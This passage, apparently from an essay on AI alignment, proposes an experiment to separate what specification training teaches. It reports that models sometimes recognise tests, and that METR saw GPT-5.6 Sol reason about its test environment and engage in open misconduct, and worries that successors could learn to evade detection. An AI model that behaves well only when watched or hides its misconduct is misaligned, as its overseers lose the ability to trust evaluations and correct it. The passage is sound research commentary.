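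So the training probably gave the models some knowledge of the specification, a habit of consulting it and a stronger tendency to follow it. An experiment with three groups of models could measure each contribution. The first group would learn only to recite the specification and apply it to hypothetical cases, the second would only be rewarded for good conduct, and the third would get the full training. If the first group behaved as well as the third, the case for treating alignment as only a matter of discovering preferences would be much stronger than it now looks.

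The researchers cautioned that models sometimes recognise a test. A model that follows the specification only when it detects a test would produce the same encouraging figures as one that always follows it. METR has a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's fairly open misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. But METR also saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.
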